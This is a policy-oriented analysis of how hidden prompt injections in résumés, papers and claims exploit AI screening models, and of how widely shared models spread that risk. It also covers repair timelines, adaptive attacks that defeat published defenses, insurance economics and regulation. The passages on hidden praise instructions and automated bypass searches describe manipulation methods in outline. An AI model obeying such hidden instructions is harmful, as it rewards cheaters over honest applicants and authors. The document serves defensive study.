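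A small improvement doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect on a model. When Keuper also tried a sentence asking for low scores, the share of favorable ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to zero. The model was easy to manipulate, but an author who wanted a good review had little to gain from it because most ratings were already favorable.

High ratings can't explain everything Collu and colleagues found, however. One of the instructions from the real papers told GPT-4o not to mention any weaknesses, but it listed them anyway. The researchers' own instructions did raise the ratings significantly, so the ratings still had some room to rise. The wording in the real papers apparently didn't work well on this model.

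The effect also varied by model, and three of Keuper's ten, including Llama 3.1 70B, barely reacted to either sentence. This is weak evidence that they were secure, because they often failed to follow the reviewer's instructions as well. In 56–70% of their reviews, they gave a rating that doesn't exist on ICLR's form, so a conference couldn't rely on them to review papers.

The review prompt also seems to matter, since Keuper got different results from Zhu and colleagues with the same model. Keuper told GPT-5 mini that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Zhu and colleagues told it to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each possible rating, chosen because all its human reviewers had given it that rating. A model that has to compare a paper with fixed examples may be harder to sway with a general request for praise. But the two studies also used different hidden instructions and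 papers, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Finally, a hidden instruction has to reach the model. Keuper found that ChatGPT read hidden text in a PDF but Google's Gemini website did not, apparently because it processed the page as an image. His success rates for Gemini come from a different setup, which passed the text directly to the model. An author who hoped to influence a reviewer using the Gemini website might therefore have failed completely, even though the underlying model was easy to manipulate.

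### Whether sharing leads to more attempts

Applicants and authors clearly try to exploit automated screening, but there is much less evidence that they try harder when more institutions share a model. In the hireEZ data, the rate of hidden text was about the same in late 2025 as in 2019–2023, although language models had become far more common in hiring. The data also don't show which model, if any, screened each résumé, so we can't tell whether widely shared models attracted more manipulation.

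Most applicants who hid text were exploiting the fact that many screening systems reward a résumé for listing the right skills. One trick can therefore threaten many employers that share neither a vendor nor a foundation model, and a polyculture wouldn't necessarily protect them.

Peer review in 2025 was an even weaker test of the claim. Most conferences had no official gatekeeper to attack, and reviewers chose their own chatbots, often against the rules. Authors could guess that a hurried reviewer would use one of the popular services, which created a loose monoculture. But if they had studied these services carefully, they would probably have noticed that their instructions had no effect on GPT-4o, then one of the best-known models. They may have tested the instructions on something else, but it seems more likely that many copied an idea they had heard about.

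In both fields, the exploits researchers have found take little effort, are widely known and don't target any particular model. Nobody has yet documented, in a real résumé or paper, the kind of exploit that is hard to find but would be worth the effort if many institutions shared a model. This could mean that such exploits are rare, or that the people who sell or use them are better at avoiding detection.

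A better test would compare manipulation rates before and after most employers in a sector adopt one vendor. Applicants would have to be able to learn of the change, which is realistic because Jobscan could identify the tracking systems of nearly all Fortune 500 companies from outside. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.9% to 1.2%, researchers would need about 18,000 résumés from each period.

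The rate might also rise for unrelated reasons, as it seems to have done in 2024, so the test needs a second sector that kept a variety of vendors. This design would take about 34,000 résumés in each of four groups, or roughly 135,000 in total, which is fewer than Zhang and colleagues had. Researchers should also record what text applicants hide in their résumés. A shift from lists of skills to text designed for the new vendor's model would be stronger evidence than a higher rate alone, because it would show that people had studied the model.

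Conference organizers may already have the data for a similar test. At AAAI-26, one AI system reviewed the papers. If the organizers kept the original files, they could search them for instructions that authors later removed, and compare the results with AAAI's submissions from the year before and with those of a conference that prohibits AI review. They would have to count requests for praise separately from text meant to catch reviewers using chatbots, because authors have more reason to include such text when AI review is banned.

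## Whether a shared gatekeeper can be repaired before it is exploited widely

If applicants find an exploit that works on a widely shared model, the harm depends on how often they use it before the supplier stops it. Someone has to notice the exploit, the supplier has to build a fix, and the fix has to reach every customer. If all this happens quickly enough, sharing could be fairly safe, even if one exploit works everywhere.

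### Three days or thirty

In the investment example, ten institutions each handled 600 applications. Suppose a shared supplier gets a fix to all ten three days after an exploit is first used, while an institution with its own model takes thirty days. An exploit for the shared model then works at ten institutions for three days, and an exploit for one of the separate models works at one institution for thirty days, so both come to 30 institution-days. If documents containing the exploit arrive at each affected institution at the same slow, steady rate, the faster repair exactly offsets the larger number of institutions exposed.

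At higher volumes, attackers may use up an institution's 600 applications before the fix arrives. The table shows how many documents containing the exploit reach a vulnerable model before then.

| Exploit documents per institution per day | Shared model | One of ten separate models broken | All ten separate models broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| 20 | 600 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 600 | 6,000 |
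| 200 | 6,000 | 600 | 6,000 |

At 20 documents a day or fewer, the shared model does better if attackers would break at least two of the separate models. At 60 a day, it does better only if they would break at least four. At 200 a day, the attackers finish before the fix arrives, so the shared model can at best do as well as the separate ones.

The number of separate models attackers would break depends mainly on the cost of discovering an exploit. At $50,000, an exploit needs 1,000 uses to break even, which is more than is possible at any single institution. An exploit of the shared model can reach that number before the three-day repair only if each institution receives more than 33 exploit documents a day, so at lower volumes the repair removes the attacker's profit. At $300, an exploit needs only six uses, and attackers could afford to break all ten separate models. A single trick, such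 as a hidden list of skills, might also work on every model. Fast central repair is therefore most useful against cheap tricks, which are the kind applicants are known to use.

### What the supplier can see and what customers can't fix

A shared supplier may repair a flaw faster partly because it sees more cases. Suppose someone notices one in every 100 exploit documents, and each institution receives two a day. Ten institutions that report to one supplier will notice the exploit after five days on average, while an institution on its own will take 50. About 100 exploit documents pass in either case. But if the same exploit works on ten separate models and the institutions don't share what they find, each has to discover it independently, and about 1,000 documents pass in total.

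The supplier can then fix the problem once for everyone. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this for an AI agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent, found a new class of prompt injections, trained the agent to resist them and released the new version to all users. The company also watches for real attacks across its services and feeds them into the same process. In hiring, Zhang and colleagues designed two hidden-text detectors, and hireEZ has put both into production.

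Customers usually can't retrain a supplier's model. They can filter documents, change its instructions or send more cases to a person, but otherwise they have to wait for the supplier to fix it. The wait may be longer if their vendor built its product on another company's model. *Aftershock* (2026) measured a similar delay in Android phones, which depend on fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of their operating system. The median fix took 21.5 days to reach the monthly versions of Android's kernel, and a quarter of the cases were still unpatched after 60 days. For Google's Pixel phones the median was 181 days, based on only eight cases.

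A developer that hosts its own model can avoid most of this delay by updating it in one place, but a screening vendor that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can't rely on such an update. In the example, adding 21.5 days to the shared model's repair time would raise the exposure from 30 institution-days to 245.

Even a very quick repair may come too late if the attacker is ready. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches its model every 24 hours, so that someone who finds an exploit benefits from only a few queries before it stops working. This assumes that the person needs time between queries to act on the answers, but a business with hundreds of résumés ready could submit them all before the patch.

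### Cylance's three-day repair

No repair times are public for models that screen applications, papers or claims. A better-documented case is Cylance, a security company owned by BlackBerry, whose AI model decided whether to let programs run on customers' computers. On July 18, 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a general way to make the model accept malicious programs. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight had not warned Cylance beforehand, so the company learned of the weakness on the same day as the public.

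*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) is the official record from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws. It reports that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files Skylight tested and 50% in Cylance's own tests, and that even unsophisticated attackers could use it.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal. By July 21 it had fixed the scoring on its own servers, and it promised new software for customers' machines within days. CERT/CC also dates the automatic patch to July 21. The repair therefore took three days from publication for at least part of the system and perhaps a little longer for the rest, which is close to the shared supplier's repair time in the example. If someone had discovered the weakness earlier and kept quiet, customers would have been vulnerable for longer.

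Cylance's fix also addressed only part of the weakness. The company added checks for tampering, adjusted the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected this to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one of the researchers said that fixing the underlying problem would require retraining the model and validating it rigorously, which is much more work than sending out a new virus signature. CERT/CC also warned that Skylight's method of finding the weakness would probably work on other companies' machine-learning products, which Cylance's patch did not protect.

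### The CrowdStrike outage

A supplier that can update all its customers at once can repair a flaw quickly, but a faulty update can spread just as fast. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a routine update meant to gather data on new attack techniques. The update contained an error that crashed their computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines.

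CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the faulty file because of a bug, and no attacker was involved. The company released major software changes in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent this kind of update without stages, through a faster channel designed for responding to new threats. CrowdStrike later promised to release these updates to a small group of customers first and to let customers control when and where they received them.

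Those precautions slow down repairs. If the supplier in the example sends its fix to one institution on the third day and to the other nine a day later, the exposure rises from 30 institution-days to 39. The extra exposure seems worth accepting to limit a faulty update to one customer, unless the exploit is spreading very quickly.

A faulty update to a gatekeeper might also go unnoticed for longer than a crash would. Mu and colleagues found that defenses can make a screening model reject many more honest applicants. If a supplier rushed out such a defense, every customer would start rejecting more honest applicants on the same day, while the software appeared to be working normally.

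### How long a fix lasts

Attackers may also find a way around the fix. If they take *T* days to find a new exploit after each repair, and each repair takes *R* days, the model is exploitable for *R*/(*R* + *T*) of the time.

| Time to find the next exploit | Repaired in 3 days | Repaired in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 75% | 97% |
| 10 days | 23% | 75% |
| 100 days | 3% | 23% |

Quick repairs help most when each new exploit takes a while to find. An attacker who keeps several exploits in reserve can make *T* close to zero.

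Published defenses for language models have held up poorly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defenses that change the prompt let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones. Because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break, their results show that these fixes can fail, but not how long a supplier could expect one to last.

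*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, in tests of AI agents that can take actions such as deleting data. An automated attacker needed 50 queries to find an attack that always got past the best single prompt defense on GPT-4.1 mini. In another run, within 62 queries, it found an attack that then worked on all 120 new tasks. But the same kind of search failed against Claude Sonnet 5 after 900 queries. An applicant who learns only whether she got an interview could not make 50 attempts quickly, but someone with private access to the screening product could make them in an afternoon.

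The attack on GPT-4.1 mini later stopped working, and the researchers could not tell whether the supplier had changed something. Customers may gain or lose protection this way without knowing it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that attacks succeeded more often against Claude Fable 5.1 (8.19%) than against its predecessor (2.72%), although different models generated the two sets of attacks. A supplier therefore needs to rerun its old tests after every update, even those unrelated to security.

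Defenses outside the model may last longer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

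The model in that test had to keep secrets, and ordinary software can recognize a secret in an answer. But a gatekeeper's answer may be just a score, and software cannot tell from an 85 alone whether it was deserved. The closest equivalent for a gatekeeper is to check the document for hidden text before the model reads it. Customers could add this check without waiting for the supplier, but it would miss exploits that do not use hidden text.

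### Whether suppliers learn of exploits in time

A supplier can start a repair only after it learns of the exploit, and many AI companies make reporting difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times, accepting reports of it in ten cases and excluding them in four. Among the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 65% gave a timeline for responding to reports, but a response can be just an acknowledgment, so these timelines reveal little about how long repairs take. Two companies excluded some AI flaws, saying they could not patch them.

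The leading AI developers share some reports with one another. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that its member companies had exchanged information about vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under a March 2025 agreement. The program focuses on dangers to public safety, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the Forum planned to extend it first to other leading developers. A trick that gets people undeserved interviews probably wouldn't be a priority, and a screening vendor that learned of one would have no obvious way to take part in the exchange.

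Dziemian and colleagues, who organized Gray Swan's contest, shared their findings more selectively. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to government institutes in the UK and the US. A developer may therefore not have received attacks recorded against a rival's model, even though many of them would have worked on its own models too.

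Broader arrangements are at an early stage. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organizations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, where companies could report incidents and near misses in confidence and the exchange would notify others affected. The Linux Foundation says no widely adopted framework of this kind exists yet (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Sharing is further along for ordinary software flaws, and in July the White House launched a clearinghouse to share and patch those that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). But a security executive whom Muncaster interviewed pointed out that when an AI agent misbehaves, there may be no patch to issue and no standard identifier to publish.

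Until such an exchange exists, employers have to rely on what their vendors tell them. The law firm Mintz (2026) advises employers to ask how a vendor detects and defends against prompt injection, and to keep people involved in decisions. Employers could also ask how long the vendor's last repair took, counted from the first known use of the exploit, and when the fix reached the last customer.

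## Who bears the cost of shared weakness, and what regulators and insurers propose

An employer can question its own vendor, but it can't control how many other employers buy from the same one. Each new customer makes an exploit for the vendor's model more valuable to an attacker, which raises the risk for existing customers. Economists call this effect of one buyer's decision on others an externality.

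### Two lenders and one popular model

Suppose two lenders, A and B, can each keep their own model or switch to a vendor's more accurate one, which would save $80,000 a year in ordinary mistakes. An exploit costs a lender $1 million if it works there. More people search for exploits that can reach more institutions, so suppose the yearly chance that someone finds one is 10% times the number of institutions it can be expected to reach.

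A lender whose model nobody else uses then expects to lose $100,000 a year to exploits. If both lenders adopt the vendor's model, the chance of an exploit rises to 20%, and each expects to lose $200,000. Suppose instead that only A adopts it, and that half the exploits for the vendor's model also work on B's weaker one, but none of the exploits for B's model work on the vendor's. (In Gray Swan's contest, 44–81% of the attacks that had beaten the strongest model worked on each of the others.) An exploit for the vendor's model reaches 1.5 lenders on average, so the chance is 15%. A expects to lose $150,000. B expects to lose $75,000 to exploits for the vendor's model and $100,000 to exploits for its own.

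The table gives each lender's yearly result in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps its own model | B adopts the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its own model | −100, −100 | −175, −70 |
| A adopts the shared model | −70, −175 | −120, −120 |

A does better by adopting whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore adopt, and each ends up $20,000 a year worse off than if neither had.

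This happens only because exploits transfer. If none did, B could keep its own model and lose $100,000 rather than join A and lose $120,000. With these figures, both lenders are sure to adopt only if between 17% and 80% of exploits transfer. Above 80%, the first lender to adopt would attract too much attention from attackers to gain anything.

Sharing can still be best. If the vendor's model saved each lender $150,000 instead of $80,000, both would adopt it and lose $50,000 each, a smaller combined loss than under any other arrangement. Even with the original saving of $80,000, sharing would leave both lenders better off if the vendor's defenses cut the chance of an exploit from 20% to below 18%.

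The table covers only the lenders' money. In hiring, some of the harm falls on honest applicants who lose interviews to people with manipulated résumés, and no employer's accounts include that loss.

### The European Central Bank's warning

The European Central Bank (ECB) has become more definite about the risk of depending on shared suppliers. In an ECB publication, *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that operational risk and "too-big-to-fail externalities" might grow if financial firms used AI widely and only a few suppliers provided it. A supplier is too big to fail when so many institutions depend on it that governments would have to rescue it, which gives it less reason to be careful. In the foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, Vice-President Boris Vujčić writes that heavy reliance on a few outside providers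 already adds to operational risk.

The same issue contains Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study focuses on banks and asset managers, which increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. Credit scoring is a gatekeeping task, and fraud detection often is too. The study found that institutions can face shared risks even when they use the same technology for different tasks. They also depend indirectly on AI through the companies they lend to and invest in.

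About 20% of EU companies used some kind of AI in 2025, up from roughly 13.5% a year earlier. Adoption is much higher among large banks. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of significant euro area banks use generative AI. These figures can't show how far a single exploit would spread, because they don't measure how many institutions rely on the same model.

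The ECB study recommends collecting better data on how firms use AI and supervising the most important providers more closely. It also recommends adapting market safeguards and strengthening supervisors' capabilities. Collecting the data seems most urgent, because supervisors can't tell which providers are critical to lending decisions until they know which models lenders use.

### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

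Five days after the ECB study, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the report's two mechanisms. Concentration means that organizations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption can affect many of them. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, designs or decision logic are similar, even without a common provider.

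Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, made a similar distinction between concentrated providers and uniform models in a 2025 report for the board. They ranked both below the difficulty of monitoring AI systems at all.

An institution that changes vendors may therefore reduce concentration but not correlation. It may not even reduce concentration, because separate products may depend on the same underlying model, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out.

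The report sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The first zone contains limited losses that existing insurance can cover in principle. The second contains risks that have an identifiable cause but can affect many companies at once. The third contains errors that are hard to understand and for which it is unclear who is liable. The fourth contains systemic risks whose size and causes nobody can determine in advance. An exploit for one vendor's model would probably belong in the second zone once someone had found it, but an insurer would have trouble placing it before then.

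These conclusions are based on 50 interviews from July to September 2026. The study did not measure how often AI systems fail together or what such failures cost. Its example of a shared technology failure, the CrowdStrike outage, did not involve an AI model.

Zurich also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells insurance against the risks the report describes. Its executives gave 36 of the 50 interviews. The partners work together on the Zurich AI Lab, which the University of St.Gallen describes as an effort to reshape the insurance industry through AI. FF News links Karolin Frankenberger, the professor quoted in the report's announcement, to the lab, though it adds that the lab gives the universities academic freedom. Zurich's interest is a reason for caution about the report's suggestion that especially large losses may need public-private schemes, because insurers would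 benefit if governments took on the losses they least want to cover. None of this makes the two mechanisms less plausible, and the experiments on transfer support them independently.

Insurers are also exposed because they use gatekeeper models themselves. Zurich's *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* cites insurers that use AI to process claims 40–50% faster. If several of them used the same model, a way of writing false claims that fooled one insurer could also fool the others.

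### Why losses that arrive together are hard to insure

An insurer can promise to pay large claims because most customers don't claim in the same year. Suppose it has *n* customers, each customer's yearly claims have variance σ², and the correlation between any two customers' claims is *ρ*. Then

Var(total claims) = *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*σ²

If claims are independent, only the first term remains. Expected claims grow in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, grows only with the square root of *n*. A larger insurer's results are therefore steadier relative to its size. If *ρ* is above zero, the second term grows with nearly the square of *n* and eventually becomes much larger than the first.

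Suppose each customer has a 10% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year.

| Customers | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, *ρ* = 0.1 | Standard deviation, *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| 100 | $10 million | $3 million | $9.9 million | $30 million |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $30 million | $949 million | $3 billion |

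The insurer has to hold capital for bad years, and its customers pay for it. If the insurer holds capital equal to two standard deviations of total claims, and that capital costs 10% a year, 100 independent customers each pay $6,000 on top of their expected claims of $100,000. With a correlation of 0.1, this extra charge rises to about $20,000. Insuring more companies barely lowers the charge when they share a weakness. With 10,000 customers and the same correlation, it would still be about $19,000, compared with $600 if claims were independent.

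Insurers usually spread risk by covering companies in different industries and countries, but a bank and a hospital may both use products built on the same foundation model. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, by Bolivar, describes a white paper in which Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warns that flaws in such models could cause losses across industries and jurisdictions at once, and that these losses are difficult to model with existing methods.

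Past claims can also mislead an insurer. If all 100 customers share one model and an exploit for it appears in 10% of years, the insurer has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a claim. If the customers used independent models with the same risk, the chance of getting through even a single year without a claim would be about 1 in 38,000. An insurer that set its prices after five quiet years of the shared model would charge far too little. *The flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) similarly argues that when employees all defer to the same AI model, losses stay low in normal times because the employees are usually right together.

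The Zurich report treats rising premiums, lower coverage limits, new exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. Exclusions were not yet common in August 2026. Insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were then mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites. Those policies may not help an institution whose gatekeeper accepts a manipulated document, because nobody has broken into its computers.

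### Limits on one vendor's share

A regulator could cap each gatekeeper vendor's share of a sector, much as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to assess, before signing a contract for an important service, whether they are becoming too dependent on a supplier. It doesn't cap a supplier's market share or apply to ordinary employers or journals.

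A percentage cap on a vendor's share of decisions suits this problem poorly because attackers care about the number of decisions they can reach. Suppose a sector makes 6,000 decisions and, as in the investment example, an exploit breaks even at 1,000. A 50% cap would still leave a vendor with 3,000 decisions. To keep an exploit from breaking even, the cap would have to be below about 17%, or about 1.7% in a sector ten times as large.

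A cap on each vendor's market share also doesn't limit how many vendors build on the same model. Ten vendors with 10% of the market each would comply with a 10% cap even if seven of them used the same foundation model and one exploit worked on all seven. A cap may also push some institutions toward weaker models, and exploits that work on the strongest model often work on those too.

### Disclosure of the foundation model

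Zurich recommends that organizations trace their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, and the ECB study calls for better data. Tracing dependencies and collecting data would both be easier if vendors had to disclose which foundation model each product uses.

European disclosure rules may not reveal which model a vendor's product uses. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including the subcontractors behind critical services. If a vendor pays a developer for access to a model, that developer could appear in the register, but a vendor that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers may have no subcontractor to list. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, with an exemption for many free and open models. The Act doesn't require these vendors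 to tell every employer that buys their products which model they use.

Regulators in 12 US states tested an AI Systems Evaluation Tool for insurers between March and September 2026, according to Insurerbrain, an insurance wiki. If states adopt such a tool, they could use it to ask insurers which foundation models they rely on.

Disclosure would not reveal all the weaknesses that products share. It would miss links created by distillation, and Mu and colleagues found that two products with the same model may differ greatly because of their settings. A public list would also help attackers choose targets, so it would be safer for vendors to report confidentially to a regulator.

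### Joint stress tests

Zurich recommends that organizations test whether they can keep critical activities running, override AI decisions or switch to an alternative when a system fails. These tests would help an institution recover from an exploit, but each institution would learn only about its own exposure. A regulator could instead run the same exploits on all the main gatekeepers in a sector and use SAR to report how few of those exploits would break most of the gatekeepers.

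DORA comes closest to requiring this. It requires certain large financial firms to undergo realistic hacking tests at least every three years, and several firms that share a supplier can be tested together. But the tests check whether attackers can get into a firm's live systems, and DORA doesn't require anyone to measure how many exploits it would take to manipulate most of a country's lending models.

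Such a test can easily make a sector look safer than it is, because testers may miss exploits. If attacks succeed against a model 0.5% of the time, as they did against Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest, testers who made 100 attempts would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing. The results would also go out of date whenever a vendor changed its model or settings. The regulator would also hold a collection of working exploits, which it would have to protect from theft.

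### Shared incident reports

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would rely on voluntary reports, but some reporting is already compulsory in finance. DORA requires firms to report major technology incidents to the authorities but lets them choose whether to share threat information with one another. In the UK, suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system must report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers.

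These rules suit outages and break-ins better than exploits of gatekeepers. A loan approved on a manipulated application may look like an ordinary bad loan, so the lender may not know there is an exploit to report. Reporting thresholds can also miss losses spread across many lenders. If a law required reports only of losses above $1 million, an exploit that cost ten lenders $500,000 each would do $5 million of damage without any of them having to report it.

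Insurers could catch some of these cases. The Zurich report predicts that patterns will emerge from claims, complaints and lawsuits at seemingly unconnected organizations. An insurer that covers several of them may notice the pattern before any of its customers do, but only after the exploit has caused losses.

### Liability and premiums tied to concentration

Economists' standard remedy for an externality, proposed by Arthur Pigou in the early 20th century, is to charge people for the harm their choices do to others. In the first example with two lenders, a lender gains $30,000 by adopting the shared model if the other keeps its own, and $55,000 if the other has already switched. A yearly charge of $60,000 would therefore persuade both to keep their own models. If the shared model saved $150,000 a year, a lender would gain at least $100,000 by adopting it, so both would pay the charge and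 switch. Unlike a cap, a charge can discourage harmful sharing and still allow sharing that is worth the risk.

Ordinary insurance premiums don't have this effect, because they are based on a lender's own expected losses, which it already had reason to consider. When B joins A on the shared model, A's expected loss rises by $50,000, and B's premium would have to include that amount to have the effect. An insurer that covers both lenders has a reason to charge B for the increase, because it pays A's claims too. A competitor that insures only B can ignore the harm to A and offer a lower price. If five insurers each cover a random fifth of the market, each bears only about a fifth of the harm that a new customer of the vendor does to the others.

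Making vendors liable for their customers' losses would help more, since a vendor would then pay for the added risk to its existing customers. But it still wouldn't pay for the added risk to anyone else. When only A adopts the vendor's model, B's expected loss rises by $75,000, because exploits developed on that model also work on B's model.

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, but only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. It wouldn't cover a bank's losses on bad loans, or an applicant's loss of a job to someone with a manipulated résumé. Institutions have to rely largely on their contracts with vendors, which often limit how much the vendor has to pay.

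The public-private schemes that the Zurich report mentions would move part of the largest losses to taxpayers. Governments already back some insurance against terrorism and natural disasters this way. An institution has little influence over how common terrorism or earthquakes are, but its choice of model affects how attractive that model is to exploit. A public scheme that charged everyone the same premium would weaken the incentive to avoid a dangerously popular model.
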